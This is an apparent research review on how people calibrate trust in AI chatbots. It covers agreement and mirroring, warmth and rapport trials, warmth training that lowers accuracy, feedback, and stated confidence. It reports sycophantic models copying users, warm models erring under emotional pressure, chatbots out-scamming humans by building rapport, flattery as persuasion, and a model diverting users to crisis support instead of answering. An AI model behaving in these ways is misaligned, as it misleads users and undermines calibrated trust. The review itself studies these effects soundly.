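Agreement can be good evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. An AI that works out the answers independently gets 80 right, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. The table compares this AI with one that copies the user's answer on a random half of the questions and one that copies it every time.

| | Never copies | Copies half the time | Always copies |
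|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they agree | 62 | 81 | 100 |
| User right when they agree | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| User's errors that the AI gets right | 24 | 12 | 0 |

When the independent AI agrees, the user can be 90 per cent confident instead of 70. The AI that always copies agrees more often, but its agreement gives the user no reason to be more confident. Copying also removes disagreements the user could have learned from.

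Judging an adviser's competence by how often it agrees can be reasonable if the user is usually right. Suppose half of all AIs are right 80 per cent of the time and the other half guess. The same user would agree with a good AI on 62 per cent of questions and with a guessing one on 50 per cent. Ten agreements in a row would raise the chance that the user has a good AI from 50 per cent to about 90. The people in Eder and colleagues' experiment who rated an agreeing model as more competent may therefore have been reasoning sensibly.

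But now suppose that one AI in every hundred always copies its user, with the rest divided evenly between good ones and guessers as before. Ten agreements in a row would then be a reason for suspicion, because there is a 68 per cent chance that the user has a copier. Even a good AI would agree ten times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, while a copier always would.

### When shared values are a reason to trust

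Similarity is useful evidence of reliability only if it is linked to competence or honest intent. A robot's German name has no such link, but shared values can have one, because advice often involves trade-offs that the user cannot easily check. For example, a patient might have to choose between a treatment that could add months of life and one that would leave them more comfortable. If an adviser weighs time against comfort roughly as the patient does, the patient has some reason to accept a recommendation without working through all the reasoning behind it.

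Shared values are not enough to justify trust. An adviser who has the patient's priorities but misjudges the odds of survival will still give bad advice. The title of a 2024 paper listed in the review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) describes justified trust as "a function of competence and alignment".

An adviser's advice must also follow from the values it expresses. A doctor who has recommended comfort over extra months of life for years, including to families who did not want to hear it, has given good evidence of holding that view. A system that mirrors each user cannot build up such a record, because it favours comfort in one conversation and prolonging life above all else in the next. Its stated values depend on who is asking, so they don't help a user predict how it will handle a trade-off the user has not mentioned. Each user sees only their own conversation, in which the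 system seems to share their outlook.

Members of low-power groups made a comparable mistake in *The Irony of Harmony*, where talking about what they had in common with a high-power group led them to expect fairer treatment than they received. Those commonalities were real, whereas the mirroring system creates the similarity by copying its user.

Developers could restore some of the lost evidence by giving a system stable values, publishing them and letting outsiders check that it follows them with users who disagree. Users would then need to rely less on trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites the argument that people need to trust less when they have more evidence for their expectations.

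### Adapting the explanation without changing the answer

A chatbot can adapt to a user without being sycophantic. People understand each other more easily when they share a frame of reference, and a chatbot that avoids jargon with a newcomer may make its answer easier to check. Some recommendations should also change with the user's values. A cautious investor and a bold one may need different funds, but both should get the same estimate of how likely each fund is to lose money.

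Some evidence suggests that designers can change a chatbot's manner without changing its influence. Eder and colleagues' participants rated the extroverted model as warmer than the introverted one (3.42 compared with 3.03 on a five-point scale), but not as significantly more competent or trustworthy, and it did not change their opinions more. However, a chatbot's manner can sometimes be harmful. Sun and Wang found that praise could raise trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and models trained to be warm can become less accurate.

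Users can check for sycophancy by asking the same question from the other person's point of view, preferably in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off. For example, someone who has described a quarrel with a flatmate could describe it again as the flatmate, keeping the facts the same. If the chatbot supports the user in both versions, its support is little evidence that either person was right. If it blames the same person both times, it has not simply sided with the user, though it may still be wrong.

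## Self-disclosure, warmth and rapport

Chatbots seem well suited to meeting Pettigrew's additional condition, friendship potential. A chatbot is available every evening and can discuss all kinds of personal matters, so it offers repeated, personal contact more easily than most people can. Although it has no life to draw on, it can also seem to reciprocate by answering a user's disclosure with one of its own.

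Conversations involving self-disclosure make people feel closer to an AI, but in the longest trials, liking, attachment and wellbeing did not rise and fall together. In other experiments, models trained to sound warmer also made more mistakes.

### Fast friends with an invented student

The exercise with the robot Doğa was a version of the "fast friends" procedure, which the psychologist Arthur Aron and colleagues devised to create closeness between strangers quickly. The questions gradually become more personal, and each person's disclosure usually makes the other feel able to reveal something in return.

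Kleinert et al. gave a 15-minute text version to 492 students in Germany. Each student answered eight questions and read a partner's answer after each one. Some students made small talk, while others had "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, though the exchange seemed live. Half the answers came from six people in a laboratory and half from PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old. The researchers had asked PaLM 2 to invent six students and answer as each of them.

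Afterwards, participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. The table shows the average scores, with higher scores meaning closer. Kleinert et al. give only combined averages for partners labelled as AI, and the last row is derived from these.

| Conversation and label | Answers written by people | Answers written by AI |
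|---|---|---|
| Small talk, partner labelled as human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled as human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, partner labelled as AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

When students believed they were talking to a human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people after deep talk, by about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk they felt closer to the real people, but the difference was not significant. Labelling the partner as an AI reduced closeness by about 0.25 standard deviations and shortened students' answers by about 8 per cent. Students who thought they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer to their partner at the end than at the start.

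The paper's title says that AI does better "only when labelled as human". The evidence for "only" is weak, because a direct test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155). Personal questions also produced about the same closeness overall as small talk (4.17 compared with 4.06). This fits poorly with the concept of friendship potential, which assumes that personal contact matters.

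Kleinert et al. suggest that the AI did well at deep talk because its characters disclosed more. The characters' answers contained more words about themselves, emotions and other people, and students tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words. The correlation was modest (0.24), and there were only 12 sets of deep-talk answers to compare.

People who confide in a stranger risk a cold response or having their words repeated to others, but an invented student takes neither risk, and the treasured memory it shares never happened. Its disclosures made students feel closer to their partner, but they didn't show that the partner was honest.

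The experiment can't show whether trust rose along with closeness. Students also played a game in which they could send money to their partner, but 47 per cent sent the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

Bastian Schiller, one of the researchers, warns in Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* that someone could deliberately manipulate emotional closeness. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulation of one such fraud, in which a scammer befriends the victim before asking for something. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. Trust in a scammer is overtrust by definition, so the chatbot's greater success at building trust made it more dangerous.

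### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of daily chatbot use, which fifteen minutes is too short to show. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one. Four of the 11 researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

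By the end of the trial, people were very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their scores near the start. But they chose how long to talk, from an average of one minute a day to almost 28. Someone whose month went badly might have become lonelier first and then talked to ChatGPT more.

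People who discussed set personal topics with ChatGPT were slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than those who talked about anything they liked, which is not what one might expect from friendship potential. Those who used either of the two voices were also less dependent than those who typed, which is surprising if a more human manner encourages attachment. People disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing felt more private.

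These comparisons are weaker than the random assignment suggests, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which itself depended on the type of chatbot. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing text users who were keener than average with typical users of the engaging voice, and those groups were not formed by chance.

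Fang and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end of the month-long trial, so their results don't show whether it rose. People who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, but either could have led to the other. The trial also doesn't show whether people trusted the right answers.

### Liking, attachment and wellbeing

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with users. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

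A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in these numbers that accompanies relationship-seeking replies, such as jokes, claims to have feelings and displays of interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they produced five versions of the model, ranging from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (unadjusted) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

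The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions with those who had relationship-avoiding ones. It leaves out the unadjusted model, so part of each gap may come from people being put off by coldness. The first four measures are in points on a 0-100 scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
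| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap remained stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Scores fell overall, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Scores rose overall, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | No detectable effect by the end |
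| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) | No detectable effect by the end |

Feeling understood and connected is the closest of these measures to rapport, and it declined during the month. Yet people became sadder about conversations ending, which Kirk and colleagues use as their main sign of attachment. Most of that increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the coming loss more than steadily growing attachment.

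The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. Researchers who measured only mood after one session could have concluded that such models were good for people.

Liking and attachment were highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version (+0.5) and lower with the strongest, so more warmth did not always increase them. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, fairly close to the most appealing setting.

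Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They found it in 23 per cent of people, but about 25 per cent would have shown it if everyone's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

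Even these signs may fall short of attachment in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance but did not report whether people trusted the model's answers more. Relationship-seeking versions of the model increased reliance by 2.7 points, although people did not find them more helpful. The reliance scale included acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so the scores may partly reflect attachment.

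People who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Yet they rated their conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Part of the gap in reliance may come from the topics, because a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

A month of conversation also affected beliefs about AI in general. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions became 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. One conversation also did little to change general attitudes in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment. The effects of repeated contact may therefore generalise more than those of a single conversation. But Kirk and colleagues changed only the model's manner, which gave people no good evidence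 about consciousness.

### Warmer models, more mistakes

People could still be right to trust a warm chatbot more if warmer chatbots were usually more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

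The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports tests on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. Warmth training increased the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. In the paper's example, most models correctly reject the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer one might treat it as an interesting possibility.

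Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. When users mentioned feeling sad, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model made no significant difference. Some questions included a false belief, like "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the question also included an emotional remark.

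This makes calibration harder because what a user learns about a model in one mood may not apply in another. Suppose the original model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong whatever the user's mood. If the average gaps applied, the warm version would get about 27 wrong in ordinary use and 32 wrong when the user was sad. A user who had correctly learned the ordinary error rate would trust the warm model too much when sad, and might also be less inclined to check its answers then.

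Four further tests helped to rule out other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points.
- Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did not produce a similar loss of accuracy.
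- Simply instructing models to be warm also increased errors, though less and less consistently than training did.

The cold version is the most informative of these controls because it shows that training on these conversations did not always do damage. However, cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth. For example, they were more concise.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training itself may cause much of the decline. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to train three small models. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

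Averaged over the trivia, misconception and medical tests, the three models' accuracy fell from 66 per cent to 59 per cent after training with no change of tone, and to 60 per cent after warm training. Warmth did not appear to reduce accuracy any further on these tests.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Ibrahim and colleagues had also found that their smallest model was the most easily damaged. The cold control used larger models, which lost accuracy with warm training but not with cold. Perhaps small models lose accuracy after almost any retraining of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly after warm training. Shi and colleagues' neutral version is also not equivalent to the cold one, because nobody had rewritten its replies.

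Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. With uniformly warm replies, average accuracy on the same three tests was 65 per cent, close to the original 66. This suggests that a model can sound warm without losing factual accuracy, although training on similar questions may have offset some of the harm.

The warm models did worse, however, on a test of whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the answers it otherwise gives. Their average honesty score fell from 50 per cent to 35. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, with direct replies for mathematics and firm ones where a user was wrong, the score was 52 per cent. A warm model may have the right information but contradict it under pressure. But warm training on the first, larger set of conversations had produced more honest answers than training with no change of tone,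 so the harm to honesty may depend on the training examples.

A user's emotions can affect a model's answers even without warmth training. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. But the same kind of remark made the models more honest on the pressure test.

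All of these trained models are small or old by current standards. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. In 390 scenarios, agreeing with the user would be a mistake, and in another 110 the user deserved support. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Of the sycophantic failures cited in the evaluation, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a user who judged a chatbot by its first answer would have missed them.

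Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy made all of them less sycophantic, but they failed more often to support users who deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of scenarios, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still caused more such failures in two of the four models tested. Developers can reduce flattery with a short instruction, but they have not yet found wording that reliably preserves appropriate support.

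### What rapport is useful for

Supporters of warm design can argue that rapport makes an AI's advice better as well as more pleasant. A patient who hides how much they drink may get bad advice from an accurate system because it lacks a fact that would change the answer. There is some evidence that rapport encourages disclosure. People who used Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking versions felt 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, and Kleinert et al.'s students disclosed more when their partner did. Neither experiment tested whether the extra disclosure led to better answers.

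Rapport might also keep people using a system long enough to benefit from it. Fang and colleagues' participants spent more time with the engaging voice than with text. But more time helps only if people gain something from it, and Kirk and colleagues found no lasting improvement in emotional or social health.

The most valuable effect would be making people more willing to accept correction, as they might from a friend, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined disputes, a warm tone did not make replies significantly more influential, though each person read only one reply from an unfamiliar system. A fairer test would measure whether people who had built up rapport over weeks were more likely to accept the AI's corrections when they were right and reject them when they were wrong.

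Critics of warm design argue that rapport makes people less likely to check what a chatbot tells them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style weakened people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition. That belief apparently protected people from false information in this study, though it may be a prejudice in other settings.

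An older survey also suggests that people treat warmth as a reason to trust. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 2,187 Chinese adults and found that, of 19 factors, perceived warmth and competence were the most strongly linked to trust in AI. The link is a correlation, and it may arise because people who already trust AI describe it more favourably.

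If warmth both raises trust and lowers accuracy, a user can make more good decisions in total while also accepting more wrong answers. In the example of 100 choices, user B scores 62 and accepts 14 wrong answers. A warmer version of the AI might be right only 73 times instead of 80, but persuade B to follow 80 per cent of its answers, right or wrong, instead of 70. B's score would then rise to about 64, but B would accept about 22 wrong answers. A company that measured only the score would call the warmer version an improvement, but it would be worse for a user deciding about medicines.

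Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers reward warmth and accuracy together in training, or use examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues' results with a tone matched to the task give this some support. But in one preliminary experiment, when they rewarded a model mainly for empathy, its factual recall and honesty got worse.

Developers have made warmth an explicit aim. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, in which the company wanted its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and a 2024 post in which Anthropic described a "warm relationship" with users. These aims carry somewhat different risks. Making a model "engaging" can easily come to mean getting people to return more often, whereas a warm relationship doesn't have to involve more use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the most engaging version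 of the model also produced the most attachment.

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking models are most appealing.

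## Errors, stated confidence and checking

Learning which of an AI's answers were right or wrong may help people calibrate their trust in it more than the social side of contact, such as how warm or equal the relationship feels. But two well-known experiments from before current AI suggest that seeing errors is not enough. People in one kept following a machine they had seen fail, while people in the other abandoned a machine that was better than they were.

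### A fire alarm and an admissions formula

Robinette, Li and colleagues at the Georgia Tech Research Institute staged a mock building fire for *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that 42 volunteers, mostly students, first followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. When the mock fire began, participants followed the robot's directions even after it had proved unreliable and after the researchers had told some of them it had broken down.

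According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only an error during the emergency stopped people from following the robot, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggested that people may have known they were in no danger, been polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. If so, they relied on the robot without trusting it much.

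Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found the opposite problem. In their first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted the percentile at which business students had ranked in their class. They then chose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank. Before choosing, some people saw how their own forecasts, the model's or both had turned out for 15 students, while a control group saw no results.

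Among people who saw both the model's results and their own, the model's average error was 23.1 percentiles and theirs was 26.7. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it, about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. The same pattern appeared in a study of 1,036 people who ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where the model's average error was about half the size of theirs.

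It may have been reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, since they had read that "thoughtful analysts" built it and may have expected more. But after seeing its errors, they were about as confident in their own forecasts as in the model's, and most then bet on their own. Their mistake was not comparing the model's error rate with their own.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. The forecasters had time to think and could use their own judgement instead, which they liked. People in the fire alarm had to act at once, beside a robot whose apparent job was to show the way out. The forecasters also saw errors on the same task they were about to bet on, while the robot's early errors came in a calmer situation. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) reports that in simulations without a realistic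 emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Both experiments measured only how much people relied on advice. They could not show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the forecasters had to pick one source for all ten forecasts and people in the fire had one robot to follow or ignore.

### Telling people whether the AI was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an AI's accuracy separately from people's knowledge of it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct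 answer after each conversation, and others never did.

The table shows how often the model won people over on the fifth question, in per cent.

| Experiment | Feedback | Right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Third, conversations only (203 people) | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
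| Third, conversations only (203 people) | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |

Success was lower in the third experiment because the last question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, whereas in the first two it was one they felt unsure about. The third experiment is also the best test of feedback, because Jones and colleagues assigned the feedback at random.

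When people received feedback, they relied much less on a model that had misled them, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it.

Feedback changed how much people relied on the model overall, but it did not make them better at judging individual answers. In the first experiment, a model with a perfect record persuaded 96 per cent of people when it argued for a wrong answer on the last question. Across all three records, 51 per cent of participants answered the last question correctly before the conversation and 47 per cent did afterwards. In the third experiment, the good record helped the model talk people out of correct answers. Following an adviser that has been right four times out of four is usually sensible, but its record gives little indication of which answer will be wrong.

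People could to some extent tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones when they had knowledge to draw on. On the earlier questions in the third experiment, about which they also felt confident, people without feedback accepted 81 per cent of the model's right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones when it disagreed with them. When the model stated an answer with no discussion, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. So a conversation can give people something to test. They resisted some of the wrong answers but, with nobody to confirm that they had been right, went on relying on the model.

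In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally. Questionnaires alone would therefore have given a more hopeful picture. Trust and reliance again differed, in the most harmful direction, since people rated one model as less accurate but relied on it just as much.

Reliance was high from the first conversation, and experience mainly lowered it. This also fits poorly with the usual account of contact, in which people start out wary and become less so through contact.

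### What the model "knows" and what people believe

Feedback arrives after an answer, sometimes long after. A warning with the answer would be more useful, and a language model produces some of the information needed for one. When it chooses between options, it assigns each a probability. These probabilities are a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people's estimates and language models' own probabilities separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Across the main experiments, 301 people read answers from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would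 get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The score was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own probabilities, and about 0.59 or 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

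People's confidence in an answer depended heavily on its wording. It was lowest when the answer began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues used this to simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty more accurately, keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's probability. In those ratings, people's overall confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of all the changes in this section, this one has the clearest evidence of improving both, although nobody in the experiment actually used such a model.

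It still did not improve people's decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched. In the earlier example of 100 choices, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. These questions were hard and had four options, so people who rejected a wrong answer still had three to choose from, and most did not know which was correct. When people overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people who can look it up or ask someone else, but these participants could not do either.

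A candid model is also limited by how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model's confidence is accurate on average, but cutting its error rate from 25 per cent to 5 per cent means withholding more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the model would withhold at least 38 right ones to block about 23 wrong ones. Some users would accept that loss when asking about drug doses, but few would for trivia questions.

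### Explanations, references and answering first

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews controlled studies, reports that explanations can increase reliance on AI without improving the decisions people make with it, even though explanations give people reasoning to check. In such cases, people rely on the AI more but not more selectively. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people noticed whether a language model's answers were consistent but were less sensitive to whether they were correct, so a model that is consistently wrong could still seem reliable to them.

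*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes users who trust answers that contain references, even invented or irrelevant ones. Their trust typically falls once they look the references up and find them faulty. References can therefore help people catch errors when they open them, but otherwise raise trust in right and wrong answers alike. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports both effects. In one study, access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and in another, citations raised trust even though they gave the answers weak support.

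Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first. It may reduce overreliance, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, but it takes effort. Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily improve calibration, since a person who becomes more stubborn will also reject more right answers.

Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that answering first offers people limited protection against a model's errors. Every participant committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before the model gave its view. In the third experiment, nearly half of those without feedback still gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain about and deferred to a model that had already been wrong four times. No group skipped the initial answer, so the experiments can't rule out that committing to one helped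 somewhat.

### Knowing more about AI

Contact between human groups seems to reduce prejudice by three main routes, of which greater knowledge of the other group is the weakest. People who know more about AI may even be less enthusiastic about it.

In seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Yet in four polls they ran, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurer would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more.

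In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much of a writing assignment they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. About 42 per cent of the students failed an attention check, but the result held without them. A comparison of 27 countries showed the same pattern after adjustment for life expectancy, education and income.

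Tully and colleagues argue that people who do not know how AI works are more interested in using it because it seems magical to them. In a survey of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI thought it less capable and feared it more, but they were also more in awe of it and more interested in using it. Their interest therefore did not come from a high opinion of its abilities.

The result depends on the task. In the last study, of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were keener to give it tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but less keen to give it tasks that seem to need only qualities people share with machines, such as logic. This looks a little like what Lee and See call specificity, where people trust AI for some functions and not others. But nobody measured how well AI did any of the tasks, so the more knowledgeable people may have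 been too cautious about the first kind. The studies are also correlational, so teaching people about AI might not change their preferences in the same way.

If knowing more about AI makes people less receptive to it but better calibrated, companies have a reason not to inform them. Tully and colleagues note that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption".

### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

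Few experiments vary both an AI's manner and its accuracy, which is necessary to compare the two explanations directly. Sun and Wang, for instance, varied flattery but not accuracy. Exceptions include a study of warmth and one in which He and colleagues built politically slanted fact-checkers.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants saw an answer beside each question from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. About half of them had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants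 could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030), and raised the odds by almost as much when it was right (p = 0.057). Someone who would have followed half of the neutral chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, would have followed about two-thirds of the warm chatbot's. The two effects are so similar that there is no sign that warmth worked differently on wrong answers. It seems to have made people rely on the chatbot more without changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones, like the change from user B to user C in the 100 choices. Yazan and colleagues instead emphasise the wrong answers, because only that result was statistically significant, and conclude that warmth amplifies overreliance.

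Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right overall. This is unsurprising because the chatbot was right half the time, so agreeing with it more would help on some questions and hurt on others. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned warmth, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

The experiment has some weak points. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warmer one), so a colder one might have produced a bigger gap. At least one "wrong" answer was debatable, since it depended on what counts as recognising internet access as a basic human right. Many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension.

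People who already trusted chatbots agreed more with both right and wrong answers. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot agreed less with both. Only self-rated familiarity with AI terms appeared to be linked to telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar were more likely to find the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less likely to find it when the chatbot was right.

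Jones and colleagues' third experiment removed the social contact for some participants, who saw only a line stating the model's answer. With feedback, the line's success rate in persuading participants on the last question was 6 per cent after four wrong answers and 25 per cent after four right ones. For conversations, the rates were 21 and 67 per cent. The odds of success were thus about five times higher after right answers for the line and eight times higher for conversations, but the difference between these increases was not significant. Conversation made the model more persuasive whatever its record, but people could also learn from the record without any conversation. On a second measure, change in confidence, the record mattered somewhat more in conversation (p = 0.049), so rapport may add a little.

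In a fourth experiment, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback each time. They did not know which adviser they had, although almost everyone with the AI guessed correctly. GPT-5 persuaded people 90 per cent of the time after four right answers, compared with 55 per cent after two right and two wrong. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The adviser's record thus affected people's reliance more when the adviser was the AI. Across the experiments, flattery was the persuasive strategy most associated with success.

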